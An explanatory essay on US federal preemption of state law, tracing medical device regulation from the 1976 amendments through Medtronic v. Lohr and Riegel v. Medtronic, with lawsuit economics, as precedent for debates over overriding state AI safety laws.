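# What medical device and car emission preemption teach about federal override of state AI safety laws

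## What federal preemption is and why it is disputed for AI

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law in the United States. Congress and the fifty state legislatures can both write rules for most products and industries. When those rules conflict, the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Banks, airlines, drug companies and carmakers work under federal statutes that override some state laws. Since 2025 Congress has been arguing over whether to override state laws on artificial intelligence as well.

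### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can displace state law explicitly by putting a preemption clause in a statute. This is express preemption, and disputes in court are then about how much the clause covers. Judges can also find implied preemption, which they infer from the structure and purpose of a federal statute. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes two kinds of implied preemption. Field preemption applies when the federal government has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or has so dominant an interest in it, that states have no room to regulate; the Supreme Court has put nuclear safety and locomotive equipment in this class. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

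A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. *Body of Preemption* (McCuskey, 2016) contrasts two Supreme Court decisions on drug labels. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue the maker of a brand-name drug over an inadequate warning, treating the federally approved label as a floor. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), it blocked the same kind of suit against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label. A patient's chance of compensation therefore came to depend on which version the pharmacist dispensed. The Court reasoned that generic makers could not obey both federal law and a stricter state duty to warn, even though they could have asked federal regulators to help change the label. Two years later, it held that the option of taking the drug off the market did not remove the conflict.

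Congress can soften an override with a savings clause or a waiver. A savings clause lists the state laws or lawsuits that a federal statute leaves alone. A waiver is federal permission for a state to enforce a rule that would otherwise be preempted, and California uses waivers to set its own car emission standards. A savings clause does not always protect a lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued over a car that had no driver's airbag, made when federal regulators let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. The car safety statute had a preemption clause that did not reach such suits and a savings clause that preserved common-law liability. The Court still blocked the suit because it would have obstructed the federal policy of giving manufacturers that choice.

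The exact wording of an express preemption clause matters because drafters copy phrases from older statutes and judges carry over the old meanings. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject is very broad. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, that phrase stops states even from policing how airlines advertise fares. "Covering" is narrower. Under the federal railroad safety statute, a state may regulate until a federal rule covers the same subject. The Supreme Court therefore rejected a claim that a train had been going too fast, because federal speed limits existed, but allowed a claim that the crossing had poor warning signals. A third type of clause displaces state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, even when a company could easily comply with both. The medical device statute of 1976 has a version of that wording.

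The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state legislatures, so a preemption clause has to give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) take this to mean that Congress cannot remove all state law from a field without a federal scheme that regulates the companies in it. That scheme can probably be quite limited, because the Supreme Court has read the airline preemption clause as giving carriers a federal right to do business free of state interference, and Congress wrote that clause while it was dismantling most federal airline regulation.

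Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court has often presumed that an ambiguous federal statute does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". It has applied this presumption against preemption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when the statute has an express preemption clause. By 2023, Adkins and colleagues report, several federal appeals courts had dropped it for such cases, while one still applied it in areas that states have historically regulated. McCuskey argues that the tradition judges invoke is partly fiction. States have long led in licensing doctors, for example, but have shared authority over food and drugs with the federal government for much of the last century. On that view, judges should check the history topic by topic and keep the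 presumption as a tiebreaker. A legislator who wants a state law to survive would do well to say so in the federal statute.

### When a lawsuit counts as regulation

A state emission limit is plainly regulation, and a product liability suit can have a similar effect even though no legislature has ordered anything. In such a suit, an injured person seeks compensation from a product's maker under state law. If a jury finds the design defective and awards damages, the manufacturer has a reason to change the design, because others with the same injury can sue too. The company can meet the jury's standard or keep paying damages.

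The classic authority for treating damages awards as a form of regulation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), a labor case. Unions had picketed a lumber business whose owners refused to employ only union members, and a California court ordered the picketing to stop and awarded the owners $1,000. After the Supreme Court first reviewed the case, the state courts dropped the order but kept the award. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, saw no relevant difference between the two, because the obligation to pay compensation is "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy" and Congress had entrusted regulation of this conduct to a national labor board.

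Labor law is an unusually exclusive federal field. In other fields, whether federal law preempts state law depends on the statute's wording. In a 2005 case on pesticide labels, the Court agreed that a common-law duty can be a state "requirement", just as a statute can. But it held that a verdict that only gives a company a motive to change its label is not a requirement, so claims over defective design and manufacture fell outside a clause about labeling.

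Blocking a suit also denies the injured person compensation, which a safety rule does not provide. Congress has sometimes addressed this, as in 1986, when it shielded vaccine makers from many suits and created a no-fault program to pay people injured by vaccines. McCuskey notes that the program may leave some of them with too little.

### One rule or many

The economic case for a single national rule rests largely on scale. A company that sells one product across the country spreads its design and compliance costs over every sale, and fifty sets of requirements either multiply those costs or push it to build for the strictest state. Federal agencies can also maintain expertise that few states could match. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the thousands of scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, and to the two resident inspectors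 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial nuclear plant.

A state may also regulate a national product more than the country as a whole would want, because its legislators answer to their own residents while companies and customers elsewhere bear most of the cost. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, which most experts considered no riskier than other food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a much weaker national standard.

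One argument for letting states set different rules is that their markets and preferences differ. Where a market is local, a rule that fits it can be worth more than the savings from uniformity. When nobody yet knows the best rule, states that try different ones will produce evidence that a single rule cannot. Adkins and colleagues also cite Roderick Hills, who argues that state regulation makes Congress a more accountable regulator, and Thomas McGarity, who argues that common-law suits fill gaps in federal rules because no agency can foresee every way companies will respond to those rules. McGarity's argument seems the most durable of these because it does not depend on states having unusual needs or clever ideas. Under a federal ceiling, nobody else has the authority to act if the agency makes a mistake or loses interest.

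Companies that seek uniform federal rules do not always get lighter ones. Critics say the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission slow innovation more than safety justifies, and a single regulator can hold up a product nationwide. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, industries tend to ask for a federal rule when they fear a growing number of state rules more than any one federal rule. Food manufacturers did so in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own nutrition labels. Congress created a national label with tough rules, which states could enforce but not change.

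### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Government can control a danger by setting safety rules in advance or by letting injured people sue afterwards. A federal override can remove either, so it matters what each does well. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four factors that should guide the choice between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer can escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

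In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of a man cutting down a tree in his yard. Liability suits this case well because the man knows far more than any agency could about the tree and the neighbor's garage, and if the tree hits the garage there is no doubt whom to sue. Liability suits asbestos less well because judging the risk takes epidemiologists, and a person with lung cancer may never be able to show whether the workplace, medical x-rays or chance was responsible. Harm can also appear decades late, or be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a suit worth bringing. But liability costs less to run, because courts have work to do only after someone is harmed, while regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell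 2012) centers on this difference.

Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm when the damages would exceed what it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Suppose an accident would cost $2 billion, and a $5 million safety system would cut its probability from 2 percent to 1 percent. The system would reduce the public's expected harm by $20 million. But the utility can lose no more than its $100 million, so the system would reduce its own expected loss by only $1 million, from $2 million to $1 million. It therefore has no financial reason to buy the system.

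If the utility pays only when it has been careless, the gap narrows but does not close. Installing the system then frees the utility from liability and saves it the full $2 million, which is still less than $5 million. The utility also has little reason to buy full insurance coverage, because 95 percent of the premium would pay for losses that bankruptcy would otherwise leave with the victims.

Regulation avoids this problem because it applies before any harm and regardless of the company's assets. But a regulator who cannot see each company's circumstances has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. In a numerical version of the 1983 model, Shavell considers parties that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If they have $60,000 in assets and only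 a 50 percent chance of being sued, that standard does better than liability, and adding liability to it gains nothing. If they have $80,000 and a 90 percent chance, liability does better than the standard, and using both does better than either alone. The regulator can then lower the standard to $70, because the prospect of a suit leads all but the least dangerous parties to spend more than that.

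A safety standard that works alongside lawsuits may therefore be too weak without them. If Congress abolished the suits in that last case and left the standard at $70, everyone would drop back to $70, and the public would be worse off than under a well-chosen standard alone or liability alone. American law mostly combines the two, and a company that obeys a safety regulation can generally still be sued. The argument for exceptions is that courts make mistakes, which the model leaves out. A company that cannot predict verdicts may keep a good product off the market, and one that has already passed a demanding safety review has some claim to protection from suits. The case for protection then depends mainly on how demanding the review was.

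### The AI dispute and the two precedents

Supporters of overriding state AI laws say that differing state rules will slow innovation. Opponents answer that the technology is changing so fast that letting states experiment is worth more than having uniform rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins find the case for a federal rule strongest for the development of general-purpose models, because most of the cost comes up front, the same model serves customers everywhere, and judging whether it could help someone make a biological weapon takes expertise that federal agencies can recruit more easily than states. They find the case much weaker for uses of AI in insurance or housing, where states already know the market. The proposal the Senate defeated in July 2025 did not distinguish between development and use. It was a moratorium that would have banned enforcement of most state AI laws for a set period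 with no federal rule in their place. Congress has seldom overridden state law without supplying a replacement.

Congress overrode state law for both medical devices and car emissions, but it divided authority with the states differently in each case. The 1976 device statute displaced state safety requirements, and the Supreme Court later read it to bar many injury suits as well, so its history is evidence of what can happen when courts interpret an override. The 1967 car emissions override lets only California, which had regulated first, seek a waiver to set its own stricter standards. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers learned from this that they could work under two standards but not more.

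## The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 and the lighter review route

### Regulation before 1976

Congress first gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1938. The agency could seize a device that was adulterated or falsely labeled and take its maker to court, but it could not require evidence before the device went on sale, as it could for new drugs. This mattered little while most legitimate devices were simple enough that an expert could see whether they worked. By the 1960s companies were selling heart pacemakers, artificial valves and kidney dialysis units, and skilled doctors often could not tell whether one was defective.

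Court cases were a slow substitute for review before sale. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's report on the bill, *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975), gives the example of the Relaxicisor, a weight-loss device that sent electric shocks through the muscles and could aggravate muscular and gastrointestinal disorders. Hundreds of thousands of people bought one, and the FDA needed five years and about half a million dollars to get it off the market. The agency first seized a Diapulse, a heat-generating machine that its maker promoted without valid evidence, in December 1965, but did not win an injunction against the manufacturer until 1972. Federal courts helped a little in the late 1960s by ruling that a nylon suture and an antibiotic testing disc were legally drugs. The FDA then classified soft contact lenses as drugs too, so that it could review them before sale.

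The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that went on sale in 1970, moved Congress to act. About two million American women used it before its dangers became widely known. It caused serious infections, many unintended pregnancies and some deaths, and it left the market in 1974. An Army doctor told senators that he could bend a paperclip into a contraceptive device and start inserting it without informing the FDA or telling his patients that it was untested. Lawsuits did not make up for the missing review. *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* (Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues, 2026) reports that women filed more than 200,000 claims, the company went bankrupt, and most claimants received roughly $750 to $2,000. The company was much like the utility in Shavell's example that cannot pay for its nuclear accident.

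In 1969 the federal health department set up a study group under Theodore Cooper, the director of the National Heart and Lung Institute. The Cooper Committee searched the scientific literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal. (Some later accounts, including Rabin and Picard's *Reassessing the Regulation of High-Risk Medical Device Cases* (2019), give 751 deaths over ten years.) Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths, and intrauterine devices for 8,000 injuries and 10 deaths. Because the committee counted only published cases, it almost certainly missed many others, and it could not show how many of the heart patients would have lived with a better device. Its count was still the best available, and its proposal to sort devices by risk became the basis of the statute.

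Some states had meanwhile passed their own device laws. California required manufacturers to get state approval before selling a new device and inspected their manufacturing. *In the Shadows of Lohr* (Reed, 2009) cites a count of at least thirteen state device statutes before 1976. Thomason and colleagues, who want Congress to copy the 1976 override for AI in health care, describe these laws as a confusing patchwork that raised costs and let bad products go wherever the rules were weakest. The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence of injuries. Nearly all the state rules that later came before the FDA concerned the sale of hearing aids, which suggests that California's approval system was unusual.

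The industry did not fight federal regulation. At the Senate hearings in 1973, a vice chairman of Johnson & Johnson, speaking for a panel of trade associations, said that manufacturers basically agreed with the bill's main provisions, though each association had changes to suggest. Dental trade representatives, however, asked for an exemption, saying premarket clearance would cost too much for such a small market.

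### Three classes and two ways to market

President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28, 1976. Congress told the FDA to sort devices into three classes. Class I covers devices with little potential for harm, such as tongue depressors and bedpans, and their makers need only follow general rules on registration, labeling and manufacturing quality. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet "special controls", which can include performance standards. Class III, which includes pacemakers and breast implants, is for devices that sustain life, are important in preventing serious impairment, or may present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Rabin and Picard put about 47 percent of devices in Class I, 43 percent in Class II and 10 percent in Class III.

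A new Class III device needs premarket approval, or PMA, unless an exception applies. The manufacturer must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. It submits reports of every study of the device, descriptions of the components and manufacturing process, samples and the proposed label. The FDA can call in outside experts and ask for more data. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) that a review took the agency an average of 1,200 hours in the 1980s.

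Congress then had to decide what to do about the thousands of devices already on sale. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, explained in the National Academies' *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) that any statute requiring advance approval raises this problem. Pulling every unreviewed pacemaker off the market would have harmed patients, so Congress let existing Class III devices stay on sale until the FDA called for premarket approval applications for each type.

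Letting old devices stay on the market while new competitors went through a long review would have given the makers of the old devices the market to themselves for years. Congress therefore let a new device skip premarket approval if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in 1976. This is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the original act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA, identifies the older device, and describes its own device's function, physical characteristics and intended use. If the FDA agrees that the two are equivalent, the new device can go on sale. An FDA commissioner told Congress in 1982 that the purpose was to let firms quickly market "me-too versions" of older devices.

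Unlike premarket approval, 510(k) clearance is based on a finding that a device is about as safe and effective as an older one, which the FDA may never have examined. A manufacturer can also claim equivalence to a device that the FDA cleared by comparison with a still older one. Small differences can then add up over a series of clearances, which critics call predicate drift, after the "predicate" device used for comparison.

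### How the stopgap became the main route

Congress expected the FDA to review the grandfathered Class III devices fairly quickly, but the agency could not keep up. Each premarket review took a great deal of staff time, the number of new devices kept growing, and the FDA had administrative and resource problems. Manufacturers had strong reasons to prefer 510(k) clearance. The average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, and the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited estimates of $50 to $2,000 per device for clearance and $111,000 to $828,000 for approval.

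A House report in 1983 found that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market as substantial equivalents. By 1990, 80 percent of new Class III devices still entered that way. Congress amended the statute that year to push the riskiest products toward full review, with only partial success. Rabin and Picard report that in fiscal years 2003 through 2007 the FDA cleared 228 Class III devices through 510(k) and approved 170 original PMA applications, so about 57 percent of those new high-risk devices still took the lighter route. Only about 1 percent of devices across all classes go through premarket approval.

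In those five years, the FDA cleared 228 of the 342 Class III 510(k) submissions it reviewed, or two-thirds, compared with an approval rate of 78 percent for original PMA applications. The common complaint that the FDA hardly ever turned down a 510(k) submission was therefore not true of high-risk devices by then, though the agency was still applying a weaker test than in PMA review. In 2009, 33 years after the statute, congressional auditors found that the FDA had still neither called for applications for some types of grandfathered Class III device nor moved them to a lower class, and that it had no timetable for doing so.

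The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, to examine the 510(k) process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that 510(k) was not a reliable screen for safety and effectiveness because the law bases clearance on equivalence, and that adjusting the process would not make it one. Clearance gave little information about whether a device was dangerous, though the report did not argue that most cleared devices were. The committee recommended replacing 510(k) with a new system that combined review before sale with monitoring afterwards. The report also describes limits on the FDA's freedom to fix the problem. The White House budget office reviews its major rules, courts review its actions, and Congress has repeatedly amended the statute, adding far more text than it removed. The FDA kept 510(k) and made smaller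 changes.

### What the states lost, and the exemption they could ask for

Section 360k(a), in the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices*, bars states from imposing any device requirement that relates to safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement. The federal requirements are therefore a ceiling. The FDA has interpreted the clause fairly narrowly since 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements*, a state rule is preempted only where a specific federal requirement applies to the particular device. States can still enforce general electrical codes, license doctors and hearing aid dealers, and set the terms on which they buy devices or pay for them through Medicaid.

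Section 360k(b) lets any state or locality ask the FDA to exempt a rule from preemption if the rule is more stringent than the federal one, or if "compelling local conditions" make it necessary and obeying it would not break federal law. A state that wants more protection than federal law offers will nearly always meet the first condition. But the statute provides only that the FDA "may" grant the request, and the agency has added that it will refuse an exemption that is not in the best interest of public health, taking into account the burden on interstate commerce.

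Massachusetts tested that condition with a law on hearing aids. Federal rules required a medical evaluation before purchase but let adults waive it. In January 1978 the state passed a law that allowed waivers only on religious grounds and also required a hearing test by a doctor or audiologist. It applied for an exemption that June. In October 1980 the FDA refused, except for hearing tests for children. The agency saw no evidence that only doctors and audiologists could measure hearing loss. It also thought the requirement might raise prices, though it conceded that the evidence on cost was inconclusive. On waivers, it had surveyed the states about compliance. Of the 39 that replied, only Massachusetts reported major problems, and it had not documented them.

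The state sued and lost. Chief Judge Frank Coffin (1982), in *Com. of Mass. v. Hayes*, held that the FDA had broad discretion and that the state had to show why its extra rule would benefit the public. Massachusetts complained that the agency's idea of public health was "synonymous with what the FDA decides to require on a national level". Coffin answered that the FDA could rely on its earlier reasoning when a state brought no new evidence, and that the agency had granted other exemptions. Both points are fair, but Massachusetts had identified a weakness in the exemption process. A state seeking a stricter rule had to persuade the FDA that the FDA's own rule was too weak, and had to gather the evidence while federal law blocked the state's rule.

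The FDA made most of its exemption decisions on a single day, October 10, 1980. The *Listing of Specific State and Local Exemptions* in the older Code of Federal Regulations covers 21 states and the District of Columbia. Sixteen of those 22 governments won an exemption for at least one provision. Every exemption concerned hearing aids, as Stevens observed in 1996. California made a much broader request, to keep the general device provisions of its food and drug law. The FDA refused, ending the most ambitious state attempt to regulate devices.

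Even the hearing aid exemptions are now gone. In 2017, Congress told the FDA to create a category of hearing aids that adults can buy over the counter and barred states from restricting their sale. The FDA's rule creating the category, *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022), deleted the agency's old hearing aid decisions. By June 2026, the federal list had one entry left, for California, and it recorded only refusals.

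### Medtronic v. Lohr

The statute did not mention lawsuits, and for about fifteen years few courts considered whether section 360k(a) blocked them. Then the Supreme Court held in a 1992 cigarette case that some damages claims amounted to state "requirements", the same word Congress had used in section 360k(a). Manufacturers began to argue that federal law protected them from injury suits, and appeals courts disagreed about whether it did.

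The case that reached the Supreme Court in 1996 concerned a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic notified the FDA in October 1982 that it planned to sell its Model 4011 lead as substantially equivalent to older ones. The FDA agreed within two months. It warned in its letter that the decision did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device" and that the company would break the law if it suggested otherwise. In 1987 Lora Lohr, of Florida, received a pacemaker with this lead. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic over the lead's design, manufacturing and lack of warnings.

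Medtronic argued that any damages claim would impose a state requirement beyond the federal ones, so the whole suit had to fail. Stevens rejected this in a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined. He wrote that Congress had passed the statute because it thought the industry needed stricter regulation, and that Medtronic's reading would give the industry immunity for defective designs. Injured patients would have almost no remedy, since they could not sue under the federal statute. He also found no sign in the hearings, reports or debates that anyone had meant to abolish product liability suits, although members of both houses knew that such suits were under way.

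The Court's majority rested the decision on narrower ground. On the design claim, it found that the FDA had required very little of Medtronic. The agency had compared the lead with earlier products and let it onto the market, without requiring a particular design or formally reviewing this one for safety. A jury that found the lead defective would therefore not contradict any federal decision about how to build it. Even the justices who dissented in part agreed that the design claim could go ahead.

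The Court also allowed parallel claims, in which a patient sues under state law because the manufacturer broke a duty identical to a federal one. Damages in such a case give the company another reason to obey the existing requirement without adding a new one. The Court voted 5–4 to let the remaining claims about manufacturing and labeling proceed, because the federal rules on those subjects applied to devices in general and did not address any particular risk of pacemaker leads.

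Medtronic lost *Medtronic Inc. v. Lohr* but won an argument that mattered later. As Reed points out, Justice Stephen Breyer and the four partial dissenters, led by O'Connor (1996), all believed that a damages claim could be a state requirement. Breyer imagined a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in a hearing aid. If that rule preempted a state regulation requiring a one-inch wire, he reasoned, it should also preempt a verdict against the company for not using a one-inch wire. The Lohrs' suit therefore survived because clearance was such a light review, and a manufacturer whose device had passed the full review could expect a different result. In 2008, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the U.S. Supreme Court barred most suits over devices with premarket approval.

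### The DePuy ASR hip

The DePuy ASR hip implant went through the lighter route and failed on a large scale. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of the hip, both with a metal ball that moves inside a metal cup. The ASR XL was for total hip replacement, and the other was for resurfacing, an operation that caps the patient's own bone instead of removing it. The FDA put metal-on-metal total hips in Class III, but because they had been on the market before 1976, a new one could get clearance by showing equivalence. The FDA cleared the ASR total hip in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. The resurfacing version could not use this route in the United States and needed premarket approval. In 2009, after reviewing the company's clinical data, the FDA declined to approve it, partly because of concern about metal in patients' blood. The total hip, which had the same type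 of bearing, stayed on sale.

Surgeons put about 93,000 ASR hips into patients worldwide, roughly 37,000 of them in the United States. As the parts wore, they could shed metal debris that damaged the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed a second operation to replace the implant. The clearest warning came from Australia and Britain, which had national registries that tracked which joint replacements had to be redone, while the United States had none. The Australian registry reported unusually high failure rates from 2007, and DePuy withdrew the hip there at the end of 2009. In 2010, data from the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12 percent of the resurfacing implants and 13 percent of the total hips had needed replacement within five years. DePuy recalled both versions worldwide that August.

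American patients could sue because the FDA had only cleared the total hip. The first verdict came in March 2013, when a Los Angeles jury found the design defective and awarded $8.3 million. The trial also revealed an internal company estimate, made after the recall, that about 37 percent of the hips would fail within five years. In November 2013, with some 12,000 suits pending, DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to roughly 8,000 American patients who had already had their implants removed. The base payment was $250,000 each. If the FDA had given the same hip premarket approval, *Riegel* would have blocked most of those claims.

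The lawsuits compensated people for harm and made company documents public, but registries detected the defect, after surgeons had already implanted tens of thousands of the hips. One bad implant cannot show that cleared devices in general fail more often than approved ones, but the case does illustrate how long the 1976 stopgap lasted. The FDA did not order manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to seek premarket approval until 2016.

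## Riegel v. Medtronic and the end of most suits over approved devices

In 1996, shortly after a heart attack, Charles Riegel had an angioplasty, in which a doctor threads a small balloon into a narrowed artery and inflates it. His artery was diffusely diseased and heavily calcified, and the label on the catheter his doctor used, Medtronic's Evergreen, advised against using it in such arteries. The label also warned against inflating the balloon beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. Riegel's doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and on the fifth the catheter burst. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. His family said he was left with permanent disabilities, and he died in 2004.

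Riegel and his wife Donna had sued Medtronic in 1999, alleging that it had designed, labeled and manufactured the catheter in violation of New York common law. The Lohrs had been able to proceed with a similar suit against Medtronic, but the FDA had only cleared their pacemaker lead. The FDA had given the Evergreen catheter premarket approval in 1994 and approved changes to its label in 1995 and 1996.

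### The Court's two questions

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), Justice Antonin Scalia concluded that the federal government had set requirements for this particular catheter, because a manufacturer must make an approved device almost exactly as its application describes and needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Scalia wrote that premarket approval "is federal safety review", unlike clearance, which the Court had treated in *Lohr* as an exemption from that review.

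He then asked whether the Riegels' claims rested on state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that the general duties of negligence and product liability law count as "requirements", and ruled eight to one that federal law preempted the claims.

Scalia also gave a practical reason. The FDA weighs a device's likely benefits against its risks, so it can approve a dangerous device when the alternatives are worse. It approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. A jury, Scalia argued, "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients the device helped are not in court. He concluded that jury verdicts deserve less protection from preemption than state regulations, since state regulators can at least try to weigh benefits against risks as the FDA does. A jury does meet only the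 person who was hurt, but the manufacturer can present evidence of a device's benefits, and many states tell juries to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

Justice Stevens, who had written the *Lohr* opinion, cast the eighth vote but rejected this account of what Congress wanted. He found no sign that anyone in 1976 thought lawsuits were holding back medical devices. He joined the judgment because he read the word "requirement" to cover common-law duties, whether or not Congress had thought about them.

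Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, argued that Congress had written the clause to deal with state approval systems, above all California's. The House committee had named California's rules as an example of what the FDA should allow to continue. Between 1938 and 1968 Congress had required advance approval for drugs, food additives, color additives and animal drugs, each time without a preemption clause, and injury suits over drugs had continued. Ginsburg reasoned that Congress had not needed a clause for those products because no state had its own approval system for them. She also repeated Stevens's point in *Lohr* that Congress had given no sign that it meant to end injury suits, and added that women had filed more than 500 over the Dalkon Shield by early 1976.

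Ginsburg would still have let a manufacturer use the FDA's approval as evidence of due care, or show that a particular claim conflicted with what the agency had decided. Scalia replied that courts apply the words Congress enacted, and that Congress could have treated devices like drugs. Ginsburg's account of the history is stronger, and Stevens agreed with it, but she lost because the Court read the statute's word "requirement" to include duties under state tort law.

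The ruling largely followed the lower courts. According to 6abc's *Justices rule on medical device case*, a news report from the time, seven federal appeals courts had already read the statute this way, and only the Eleventh Circuit and the Illinois Supreme Court had disagreed. The ruling also covered few products, though they were the kind of device on which a patient's life may depend. In 2005 the FDA granted premarket approval to 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through the 510(k) route.

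### What an injured patient can still claim

*Riegel* left room for the parallel claims that *Lohr* had allowed, but an earlier decision, *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), limits them. In *Buckman*, patients with bone screws in their spines sued a consulting firm that had helped the manufacturer get clearance. They said the firm had deceived the FDA by presenting the screws as meant for arm and leg bones. The Supreme Court held that federal law impliedly preempted the claim because the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and the statute reserves enforcement to the federal government. The Court also worried that companies afraid of such suits would bury the agency in unnecessary paperwork.

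The two decisions leave what lower courts call a "narrow gap". A patient must show that the company violated a federal requirement, because otherwise *Riegel* blocks the suit. The patient must also rely on a duty that state law would impose even if the federal statute did not exist, such as the duty to manufacture a product carefully. A suit based only on the company's violation of FDA rules fails under *Buckman*.

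In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Margaret Bausch sue over defective manufacturing after her Stryker hip implant failed. The implant had premarket approval, but six days before her operation the FDA had told Stryker that its manufacturing process for the device violated federal standards. The company later recalled a part with the same catalog number as hers. Her suit could proceed because she accused the company of violating federal rules, and state law would have made a careless manufacturer liable even without those rules.

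*Wieder v. Advanced Bionics*, which a federal court in New York decided in March 2026, fell outside it. Fluid allegedly seeped into an infant's cochlear implant and shorted it out, and a replacement operation only partly succeeded. The family said the defect came from workers applying silicone sealant by hand without proper quality control, citing a recall and a study showing a high failure rate. The court dismissed the manufacturing claim because the family had not identified a specific federal rule that the company broke. The family named one only after a magistrate judge had recommended dismissal, and the court refused to consider it. *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*, a commentary from Reed Smith, a law firm that defends device makers, concedes that the allegations might have been enough for an ordinary product.

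The practical difference between the two cases was the FDA's letter to Stryker. The approved specifications are confidential, so a patient usually cannot see them, but the *Wieder* court held that a patient must still identify how the device departed from them. Someone injured by a badly made device therefore has a much better chance of suing if the FDA has already caught the manufacturer. A claim that gets past preemption may still fail. The trial court in *Riegel* let the couple pursue a claim that Medtronic broke federal manufacturing standards, then ruled for Medtronic on that claim too before trial.

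Other rulings from 2026 follow the same pattern. In February a federal court in New Mexico dismissed an entire suit over an approved Nevro spinal cord stimulator, largely on preemption grounds, an outcome that the law firm Reed Smith calls "par for the course" in *Hardly a Shock* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that in *Galdamez v. Abbott* a California state court found most claims over a heart pump preempted and refused to hold the manufacturer responsible for the hospital's emergency response. Patients have also tried to defeat preemption with *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A Missouri federal court left the device makers' defense intact in 2025, according to Cooper's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express-Preemption Defense*.

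### The Sprint Fidelis lead

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was a lead, a thin wire that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart so that the device could sense a dangerous rhythm and deliver a shock. The FDA approved it in 2004 as a supplement to its approval of an older Medtronic lead, without requiring a trial in patients. Doctors implanted about 268,000 Fidelis leads worldwide.

Some of the wires fractured. A broken lead could give a conscious patient a series of violent, needless shocks, or fail to deliver a shock during cardiac arrest. Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis in October 2007, after identifying five deaths in which a fracture might have played a part. Most patients had to keep theirs because removing a lead from the heart can be fatal.

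*Riegel* came four months later. Thousands of patients had sued, and a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their consolidated cases in January 2009. The Eighth Circuit affirmed in October 2010. It treated the design claims as an attack on the FDA's decision to approve the lead. The patients also said Medtronic had been slow to report fractures to the FDA, but the court held that this claim was an attempt to enforce the federal statute, which *Buckman* forbids. The manufacturing claims failed because the patients had not identified a specific federal requirement that Medtronic violated. One judge dissented on that point, arguing that the patients could not be expected to be so precise without access to the company's records.

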